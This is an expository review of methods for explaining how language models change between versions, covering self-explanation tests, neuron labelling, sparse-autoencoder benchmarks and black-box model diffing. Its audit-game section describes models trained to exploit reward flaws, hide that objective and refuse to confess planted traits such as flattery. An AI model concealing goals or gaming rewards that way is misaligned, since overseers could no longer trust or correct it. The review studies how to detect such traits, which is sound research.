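In one example, GPT-4 says that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it says that pork belly isn't. The explanation is sensible and its facts are correct, yet it misleads the reader about how GPT-4 answers a closely related question.

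To run the test on a larger scale, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. They calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = questions on which the model gives the implied answer ÷ questions with an implied answer

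generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions

Suppose a chatbot advises a user to rest and explains that mild symptoms usually pass. The explanation implies that the chatbot would give the same advice in response to eight of ten other messages. If it does so for six of those eight, the explanation's precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The explanation "mild chest pain usually passes" would apply to a narrower set of messages, so its generality would be lower, though its precision might be higher.

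On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Guessing would give about 50%. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise than those written afterwards, which is surprising if the earlier ones guide the answer. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012), even though people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make them more precise.

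The measure does respond to bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen. But they did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, even though someone who knows the subject, and knows that GPT-4 is usually right, could do quite well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) adds this comparison by collecting predictions before and after people see the explanation, as Hase and Bansal did for classifiers. People's background knowledge can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. If a model writes that omnivores can use chopsticks, people expect it to say that pigs can, but it may say they can't because it wrongly treats pigs as herbivores.

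The hint test can reveal a cause that the explanation omits, and counterfactual simulatability can reveal a stated reason that the model doesn't apply elsewhere. A model could easily fail one test and pass the other. For example, it might follow the professor's hint, justify its answer with a principle of chemistry and then apply that principle to every related question. Its explanation would have perfect precision but omit the hint, which was the reason for the original answer.

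### Scoring the labels on features

Researchers who look inside a model need labels for far more units than people can inspect. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated both the labelling and the scoring for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Others have since applied the approach to the features that sparse autoencoders find.

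*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how to label a neuron and score the label. GPT-4 reads the passages on which the neuron is most active and writes a short label. A second copy of GPT-4 then receives the label and some new text and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated.

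Most labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's labels were worse than human-written ones. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 on a mixture of high-activation and random passages. The average rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched for directions that were easy to label, instead of using single neurons. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search optimised the same score.

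A label can also score well when it is too broad. *Open source automated interpretability* describes a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word stop" is too broad. Suppose a test passage has 100 tokens, five of which are "stop", and four of those follow "don't" or "won't". If activations are either 1 or 0, the label predicts five active tokens where there are four, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.89. In a passage where only one of the five follows "don't" or "won't", the correlation is 0.44. Researchers who test mostly on passages that activate the feature will therefore tend to overrate broad labels. They can instead ask a model which whole passages contain the feature, which takes less compute and lets them include passages that should not activate it.

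Even an accurate label may describe only when a neuron is active and miss what the neuron does. Bills and colleagues proposed a causal score to address this. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations ÷ change with the neuron's average activation)

If the predicted activations change the output by 0.02 and the average activation changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.80. Calculating this score takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute.

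In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in two ways. They checked whether each neuron was active on all texts about the labelled concept and no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates on the first test, and changing the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on the second.

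### Benchmarks for internal features

Three benchmarks from 2025 compare methods for finding features on tasks with more definite answers. They are mostly discouraging about sparse autoencoders.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders that rebuild activations more accurately from few features are also better in other ways. One measure of accuracy, called loss recovered, compares the model's error in predicting text when it uses the rebuilt activations with its normal error and its error when the activations are all zero. If the error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations at zero and 2.4 with the rebuilt activations, the rebuilt activations recover (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0), or 95%, of the performance.

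Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. Some of these test whether features keep concepts apart. One, for example, changes features so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks that it still gives French as the city's language. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse than some others at rebuilding activations but best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. For most other designs, adding more features improved rebuilding and automatic label scores but made concepts harder to separate, a problem those two measures alone would not have revealed.

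Matryoshka was better at removing an unwanted concept, such as gender from a classifier of professions, in a model with 2 billion parameters but not in one with 160 million. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents such concepts too weakly for the test to work.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares features with much simpler methods on two tasks, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma models. In detection, a method has to tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In steering, the method has to make the model bring the concept into its answers. An LLM judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept's presence, relevance to the user's request and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic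 mean of the three. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the request.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
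| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The concepts came from the autoencoders' own labels, yet features chosen by label were poor at detecting those concepts. Using labelled examples to choose features raised the detection score to 0.917, which suggests that bad labels caused much of the problem. But counting words did almost as well without looking inside the model. Good detectors were often poor at steering. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection and one of the worst for steering, so finding a concept in a model's activations is poor evidence that changing those activations will change the output as intended.

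Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think these results were unfair to autoencoders. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. They call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right, because LoRA was well behind prompting in Wu and colleagues' results, and needing supervision reduces the advantage of discovering concepts that nobody has named.

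*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests causal claims directly with four tasks and five models. One track scores how well a method finds the circuit that performs a task. The other scores how well a method locates a variable inside the model, and checks the claim with an intervention, as causal abstraction requires. Autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons on this second track. The best method was distributed alignment search, in which the researcher specifies the variable in advance and an algorithm searches for directions that behave like it.

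Later entrants have improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on the benchmark. Combining several methods helped to find circuits, and non-linear methods were much better at locating variables. The non-linear results need some caution, because a very flexible method might fit the examples by constructing a variable that the model doesn't use. The benchmark also favours methods that require the user to know what to look for, and an investigator who wants to explain why a chatbot has changed often doesn't know this.

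### Audits with a known answer

In an audit game, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and ask investigators to find it. This tests whether tools and explanations help someone discover an unknown fact about a model.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signals and to conceal this objective, then gave the model to four teams. Three of the teams found the objective. This result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and participants cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

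In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 traits, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each trait in two ways, with either example conversations or documents that described the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned one model at a time and then made ten guesses about its trait. It succeeded if an LLM judge decided that any of the guesses described the trait. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

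With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best added tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses another model to write many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text, outside the chat format. Letting the agent write such openings itself made no difference. Two other tools that generate varied prompts reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that look inside the model were less useful. On models trained with documents and the weaker of the two methods for training them not to confess, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case. With them, the agent found scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two prompt-writing tools.

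These rates depend on the agent as well as the tools. Haiku is a fairly small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of internal evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the traits. The best tool found 86.6% of traits in models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, perhaps because continuing plain text resembles how those models learned the trait. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A trait that a real developer introduces unintentionally may resemble neither kind, and could be harder to find if it is spread more widely through the model.

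## What counts as a change, and as an explanation of it

The agent in AuditBench examined one model at a time. Someone explaining an update has two versions and has to show that they differ before asking why. This can be difficult, because answers vary by chance and a badly chosen test can make a small change look enormous.

### Defining a behavioural change

Ciaperoni and colleagues start with a reference model, M₁, and an updated model, M₂. A metric B gives each of them a number for some behaviour, and a threshold ε sets how large a difference must be to matter. The behaviour has changed if

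|B(M₂) − B(M₁)| > ε.

In their medical example, B is the percentage of urgent messages for which a model recommends immediate help. The original model does so 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises the rate to 90%, and a new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. If ε is 10 percentage points, the 5-point rise doesn't count as a change, but the 70-point fall does.

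Ciaperoni and colleagues leave ε to the investigator because it depends on the application. Ten points looks too lenient for emergencies. If a million people a year described an emergency to the chatbot, a five-point fall would mean 50,000 fewer of them were told to get help.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. Imagine that the investigator uses 100 prompts, and the number of answers recommending urgent care falls from 90 to 20. If *a* answers lose the recommendation and *b* answers gain it, then a − b = 70. Only ten answers lacked the recommendation before the update, so *b* is at most 10. The total number of answers that flipped is

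a + b = 70 + 2b,

which is between 70 and 90. The net change shows how much worse the advice became overall, and the number of flips shows how many people would get different advice. If 80 answers got worse and ten improved, a good explanation of the fall may be no help with the ten.

Ciaperoni and colleagues also score individual prompts, so an investigator who follows their method can count flips, but their threshold for a change applies to the average score. If an update made the chatbot miss 15 emergencies it used to catch and catch 15 others it used to miss, the average would stay the same, and the update would not count as a change by their definition.

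### Allowing for noise

Two versions that behave identically on average will still produce somewhat different scores. If an investigator tests each version on its own random sample of n prompts and finds rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For rates of 85% and 90% with 100 prompts each, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so the 5-point rise could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts each, the margin would be about 3 points, and the same rise would be hard to attribute to chance.

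Giving both versions the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise. McNemar's test, which Ciaperoni and colleagues use, counts only the answers that flipped between versions. If the update had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and five flips would all go in the same direction about 6% of the time. A net rise of five could also come from 15 flips one way and 10 the other, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 42% of the time, so it is much weaker evidence that the update had an effect.

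A difference can be too large to be chance and still too small to matter, so investigators need to check it against both the noise and the threshold. In their experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues found a fall of 18.3 points, with a 95% interval from 8.6 to 29.0. The fall is very probably real, but it might be smaller than their threshold of 10 points.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) combines the two checks. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions and scores their answers. The test uses a neural network to place what are in effect bets that the two sets of scores follow different patterns, and the network keeps learning as more prompts arrive. The test reports a shift once the winnings exceed 1/α times the original stake, where α is the rate of false alarms the auditor will accept. If α is 5%, the winnings must exceed 20 times the stake. A separate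 tolerance setting allows for differences too small to matter.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had kept available to developers. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

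Some users took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, and some declared that it was. Zou cautioned that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. When the models appeared to reason, they mostly listed the divisors to check and then gave an answer without doing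 the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their guesses had changed.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which may appear only with the right prompt, from its behaviour, which is how it responds to a particular prompt. They argue that capabilities come from pre-training, so updates should change behaviour a great deal but leave capabilities largely intact. This assumption is less safe for current models, because developers now use reinforcement learning after pre-training to make models better at mathematics and programming.

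Chen and colleagues later revised the study to include composite numbers. In the revised test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If half the numbers were composite, a model that called every number composite would score about the same as the June version, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of that version. But the March score is far better than guessing, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the March version was just as bad.

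The choice of composites may explain the discrepancy. To prevent shortcuts, Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites between 1,000 and 20,000 that are the product of two primes above 30. This excludes about 95% of the composites in that range. A model that can detect divisibility by 5, as in 4,515, but not by 31 could do well on ordinary composites and fail on theirs.

The programming result depended even more on the scoring method. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, so the code no longer ran when submitted unchanged. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4's success rate was 52% for the March version and 70% for the June version. The test had only 50 problems, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but fairly good evidence that it had not become much worse.

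In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version still put its answers in brackets, but it consistently capitalised the first letter. Scoring that ignored capitalisation might have shown no change.

The best evidence about capability comes from a test in which GPT-4 counted "happy numbers". A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 19 becomes 82, then 68, then 100, then 1.

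| Instruction | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 did slightly better in June than in March, but by June the instruction barely helped. On the original prime questions, its average answer had shrunk from 821 characters to about four, so it seems to have stopped reasoning when asked to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said in a talk that October that bringing out the capability required slightly different prompts. The happy-number results fit this view but don't prove it. Showing that the capability survived would require a prompt with which the June version matched the March score.

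Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the distinction is little comfort to users. Software that depends on GPT-4 returning bare code will break when the model stops doing so, whether or not the model can still program.

In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell by only about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 points, while 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these flips could be noise. To estimate how many, an investigator can run the same version twice, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version differed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, but the March and June versions differed on 27%. Noise can explain only a small part of that 27%.

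### Four questions inside "why did it change?"

In 2023, many people inferred a motive directly from a measured difference. A popular theory was that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that the study didn't suggest it.

Asking why a chatbot changed can mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Possible answer in the chest-pain case | Evidence needed |
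|---|---|---|
| Which behaviour changed? | The chatbot recommends urgent care less often when users play down their symptoms | Matched prompts given to both versions |
| Which internal difference produced the change? | A feature that represents urgency is less active | Activations from both versions, and patching between them |
| Which training or deployment cause produced that difference? | New training examples favour reassuring answers | Training records, and a model trained without those examples |
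| Which decision by the developer led to it? | The developer wanted fewer needless emergency calls | Internal documents or the people involved |

Answering one question often leaves the others open. Ciaperoni and colleagues' experiment suggests that the same training may change two models in different places. A training cause may also be an accident that the developer never considered, and the relevant decision might then be releasing the update without testing for it.

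An update may change behaviour that the developer was not trying to change. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier researchers who asked models to describe their own changes asked about behaviours they had chosen and trained into the models. The paper instead asks for an explanation of any change that matters for the model's alignment, including side effects. This is closer to what an investigator faces when they know what the developer intended but not what the update did.

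In 2023, outsiders could answer only the first question with any confidence. GPT-4's rate of direct answers to sensitive questions fell from 21% to 5%, and Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that fine-tuning might have exposed one version to more questions about primes and the other to more about composites. Both guesses are reasonable, but neither team had the records to check them. In the blog post *20th July 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here." He doubted that GPT-4 had become less capable and thought it more likely that users were noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off.

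### Why two explanations may not be enough

A comparative explanation is a contrastive explanation of the difference between two versions, with the old version's behaviour as the foil. Ciaperoni and colleagues write it as the output of a method Φ applied to both models and the developer's intervention, I:

comparative explanation = Φ(M₁, M₂, I).

Comparing two separate explanations can mislead, even if each is accurate. For example, attributions for the message about mild chest pain might show that in March, "chest pain" contributes 6 units to the chatbot's choice of advice and "mild" contributes 2, while in April each contributes 2. Many heat maps show shares of the total, so "mild" would rise from 25% to 50%. A reader would conclude that "mild" now has more influence on the advice, when its contribution is the same and the contribution of "chest pain" has fallen.

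The two explanations may also be about different outputs. An attribution for the March answer might show which words favoured calling an ambulance, and one for the April answer might show which words favoured resting. To compare them, the investigator has to choose one piece of advice and measure how much each word supports it in both versions. A similar problem arises inside the model if she trains a separate sparse autoencoder on each version. The two lists of features won't match, so she needs a shared list to compare the versions.

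Even a well-aligned comparison may produce too many differences. Anthropic warns that a tool for comparing models with different architectures can turn up thousands of features in a single comparison. The investigator still has to find the ones that matter and connect them to something the developer did.

Outsiders often can't take that last step because they don't know what the intervention was. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore allow methods that look for differences without this information. These methods can help answer the first two of the four questions but are much less likely to answer the last two.

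### Ten criteria

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten criteria, grouped under four headings, for comparative explanations and the methods that produce them. The third column shows how they apply to the chest-pain case.

| Heading | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | Aligned measurement | Both versions receive the same messages, and the investigator analyses them in the same way |
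| Comparability | Localisation | The explanation identifies where the change is, such as a layer or a feature |
| Comparability | Contrastive relevance | The difference goes with the change in advice and is not just as large where the advice stayed the same |
| Validity | Robustness | The explanation survives rewording the messages or repeating the training |
| Validity | Specificity to the intervention | A placebo update, such as fine-tuning on sound medical advice, does not produce the same difference |
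| Actionability | Causal verifiability | The explanation makes a prediction that an intervention can test, such as patching March activations into April |
| Actionability | Operability | The developer can use the explanation to restore the old advice with little damage to other answers |
| Monitoring | Onset localisation | Checkpoints saved during training show when the difference first appeared |
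| Monitoring | Traceability | Each claim is linked to the prompts, data and settings behind it |
| Monitoring | Clarity and calibrated claims | Readers can understand the explanation and tell a correlation from a tested cause |

Most of these are familiar standards adapted to a pair of models, but Ciaperoni and colleagues find no close counterpart for two, specificity to the intervention and onset localisation. Specificity is the more valuable addition because almost any fine-tuning alters a model's activations. An investigator who compares only the March and April versions can therefore easily mistake a general effect of training for the cause of the new advice.

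Which criteria someone can test also depends on their access. Matched prompts are enough to test some of them, but an outsider normally can't create a placebo version or obtain intermediate checkpoints without the provider's help.

Ciaperoni and colleagues want explanations to satisfy the ten criteria as far as possible, but they set no general pass marks. This makes it hard to choose between two explanations that do well on different criteria. Contrastive relevance, specificity and causal verifiability bear directly on whether an explanation is true. Operability measures whether it is useful, and a true explanation may offer no convenient fix if the change came from dozens of small adjustments. Onset localisation is helpful evidence, but an explanation can be correct even if nobody saved the checkpoints.

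The clarity criterion seems too weak. It requires an explanation to be understandable to its audience but doesn't require anyone to test it with that audience. People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to what they can do with them, so a better test would be whether readers can use an explanation to predict which other messages will now get different advice.

### Do we need comparative explanations?

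Ciaperoni and colleagues answer three objections to their position. One is that testing the two versions is enough, so explaining the difference is unnecessary. They reply that testing only describes a change. Without understanding the mechanism, developers can't anticipate future changes or make targeted repairs, and a model that passes an audit may fail after a minor update.

This is right about bare scores. Nobody could tell from GPT-4's drop from 97.6% to 2.4% that it had switched from one guess to another. But Narayanan and Kapoor discovered the switch without looking inside the model, by changing the questions. Chen and colleagues didn't look inside either, and recovered the working code by deleting the formatting marks. Anthropic has automated this sort of investigation for single models with a pipeline called CHIVE. An AI agent edits a prompt, measures the effect over 30 responses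 and uses the results of many such experiments to support an explanation. An investigator could run the same experiments on two versions of a model.

Developers can also sometimes repair a model without an explanation. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's excessive flattery by restoring the earlier model, which didn't require it to know what had changed inside. With this approach, users lose any improvements the update made. An explanation is more valuable when a developer wants to keep most of an update and remove one effect. Ciaperoni and colleagues assert that knowledge of mechanisms also helps developers anticipate future changes, but they don't demonstrate this, and it remains an open question.

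Another objection is that existing methods for explaining a single model are sufficient. Explanatory underdetermination is a convincing reply when the aim is to explain a change, even if a developer seems to need only the April version. If she deletes a line from the April system prompt and the old advice returns, she has created a second version and compared the two. She also needs the March prompt to know that the line was new.

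Many purposes, though, don't require knowing what is new. If the chatbot tells people with chest pain to rest, its developer should fix that whether the fault appeared in April or had been there for a year, and a single-model explanation might be all she needs. The history matters more if she wants to know which part of her training process to correct, or if a regulator wants to know whether the company should have caught the problem before release.

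The last objection is that researchers already have methods for comparing models, so a new framework only adds formality. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that these methods can produce plausible but incompatible explanations, and that researchers have no agreed way to choose between them. Their experiment relies on existing tools, so their contribution is mainly a standard for judging the results. Such a standard seems useful when one comparison can return thousands of features, but its value depends on whether it helps investigators reach more accurate explanations.

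## Finding what changed from the outputs

Chen and colleagues decided in advance to test ChatGPT on prime numbers, code and a few other tasks, so they could find changes only in those. An investigator who doesn't know what an update altered can search for changes with black-box model diffing. She gives both versions the same varied prompts, asks a language model to read the paired answers and propose differences, and checks each proposal on new prompts.

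### Proposing differences and checking them

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) built *VibeCheck*, a system of this kind that describes the character, or "vibe", of a model's answers. They define a vibe as a scale on which two answers can differ, such as formal to friendly. GPT-4o reads answers to five prompts at a time and proposes scales, and the system keeps the ones that come up most often. Two other models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each scale. Each judge sees every pair twice, once in each order, and the system records a tie if the judge's verdict changes with the order.

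A scale survives if the two judges agree reasonably well and one model tends to come out higher:

separability = (pairs where A is higher − pairs where B is higher) ÷ all pairs

Suppose the judges compare 100 pairs of March and April answers on a scale from urgent to reassuring. April is more reassuring in 50 pairs, March in 20, and the rest are ties. The separability is (50 − 20) ÷ 100 = 0.30, well above VibeCheck's minimum of 0.05. The system then trains a simple classifier to predict from the verdicts which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o searches the pairs that the classifier gets wrong for differences that aren't yet on the list.

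Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real users' conversations. Llama joked more, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Using the differences the system found in its first round, the classifier identified the right model in 69% of held-out pairs, compared with 72% using a ready-made list of ten common differences. After three rounds it reached 80%, so the system's advantage came from revising its list using the pairs it had misclassified. Both lists predicted which answer users preferred only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

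Dunlap and colleagues also checked VibeCheck against an earlier study in which 200 people compared answers from GPT-3.5 with answers written by humans. The system found most of the characteristics those people had listed, but it missed GPT-3.5's tendency to make up facts. The researchers attribute this to the model that proposed the differences, which is plausible, since a model that fails to detect false statements would not report them as a difference. They also warn that running VibeCheck twice can produce different lists.

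### What makes a description useful

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares an improved pipeline of this kind with one that uses a sparse autoencoder. Both pipelines start from two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

In the simpler pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Flash describes each difference between the two answers in a pair, and clustering software groups similar descriptions. Gemini then summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "gives shorter answers". Finally, the pipeline attributes the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's descriptions, or drops it if that model is named in fewer than 65% of them.

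The other pipeline applies its autoencoder to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, rather than to the models being compared. The reader processes their answers, and the pipeline selects the reader's features that are active on many more of one model's answers than the other's. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses about how the models differ. Kempf and colleagues gave the reader the prompts as well as the answers, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

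They wanted hypotheses that hold on new prompts, interest a researcher, and are neither too narrow ("uses '|' more often") nor too broad ("produces better responses"). Three language models rated interest and abstraction from 1 to 5. To test whether a hypothesis holds, a judge read both models' answers to 500 held-out prompts. It did not know which model the hypothesis was about, and for each prompt it chose the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither:

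frequency = prompts where the judge chooses an answer ÷ all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it chooses the expected model's answer ÷ prompts where it chooses an answer

Suppose the hypothesis is that April recommends rest more readily than March. If the judge chooses April on 36 of the 500 prompts, March on 4 and neither on 460, the frequency is 40 ÷ 500 = 8% and the accuracy is 36 ÷ 40 = 90%.

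Earlier work combined the two numbers by subtracting wrong choices from right ones. Kempf and colleagues show why this is misleading. A hypothesis that applies to 50 of 500 prompts and is right every time scores 50 − 0 = 50. One that applies to all 500 and is right on 275 of them also scores 275 − 225 = 50. The first describes a rare but reliable difference, while the second is barely better than guessing.

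One experiment compared an ordinary Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both pipelines found that the copy gave harmful advice. The simpler pipeline's version of this hypothesis had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts. Only the simpler pipeline detected that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the ordinary model.

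The most realistic experiment compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable version and a preview from September 2025. These are some of the hypotheses about the preview:

| Pipeline | The preview release… | Frequency | Accuracy | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% | 3.0 |
| Autoencoder | uses more table syntax, such as pipes and hyphens | 9.2% | 95.7% | 1.33 |
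| Language model only | structures answers with headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 3.0 |
| Autoencoder | uses more headings and lists | 72.4% | 78.7% | 2.67 |
| Autoencoder | uses more mathematical symbols and units | 18.8% | 78.7% | 2.67 |

Kempf and colleagues then counted the answers that contained tables or equations. The share with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Even if they had counted only 500 answers from each release, the 5.9-point rise in equations would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These counts are the best evidence in the paper because they don't depend on a judge's opinion. Google had not documented either change.

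Across the experiments, the two pipelines had similar frequency and interest scores. The simpler one produced more abstract hypotheses, and the judge accepted more of them on the data they came from. On the Gemini releases, though, its hypotheses averaged 63% accuracy, compared with 72% for the autoencoder's. The better choice depends on the user. A doctor reviewing a medical chatbot probably wants to know that it has become more reassuring, while a programmer whose software breaks on an unexpected pipe character needs the low-level description.

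The scores have weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed, summarised and judged the hypotheses, so one blind spot could affect every step. The judge was also told not to use outside knowledge, so its support for the hypothesis that the fine-tuned Qwen model made up more facts, with an accuracy of 71%, is weak evidence. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply only to the differences a pipeline finds and don't measure how many it misses.

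### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts will miss any change that those prompts don't trigger. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team describes "diffing agents", language models that choose their own prompts as they go.

The team runs the agent from 50 different seeds, each a simple prompt such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent has up to ten turns per run. In each turn it can send prompts to both models, request up to five answers at a time from each, and use the results to decide what to ask next. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. When it notices a pattern, it must test it on different prompts, look for exceptions, and state what the difference is and when it occurs. If the pattern does not hold up, the agent should report that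 it found no difference.

Retesting matters because an agent that looks at enough traits will find accidental differences. Suppose two identical models each use an emoji in half of their answers. If each model answers five times, the chance that one uses an emoji every time and the other never does is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. But an agent that compared 200 independent traits like this would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one such split. The DeepMind team therefore ran the agent on pairs of identical models, where any reported difference must be false. False reports were rare, and the team expects they would be rarer if a separate agent did the validation.

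The team also needed cases with a known difference, so it took two copies of a model and gave one a secret instruction, such as never to use the letter "e" when the prompt mentions an animal. An instruction in the system prompt can affect all of a model's answers, so the team inserted the instruction only when another model confirmed that the trigger was present. The team used seven triggers and three behaviours. Some triggers were common in the seed prompts, but only 4 of the 50 seeds mentioned an animal and none contained a spelling mistake, so the agent had to come across those triggers by itself.

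A language model scored each finding, with up to 0.5 for the trigger and 0.5 for the behaviour. A trigger or behaviour that was correct but too narrow earned 0.25. In one case, the model had instructions to reply in French to prompts under 30 words. The agent reported that it replied in French to English prompts shorter than about 175 characters, and received full marks. In another case, the model was supposed to use British spelling when the prompt contained spelling errors. The agent instead reported that the two copies answered "Are you Gemini?" differently, and scored zero.

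The agent often found all or part of the planted difference, and it was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. The team warns that this could be due to the triggers and behaviours they chose. If the pattern holds more widely, it is a serious limitation for someone investigating an update. Knowing that a chatbot sometimes tells people with chest pain to rest is much less useful to a developer than knowing which messages get that advice.

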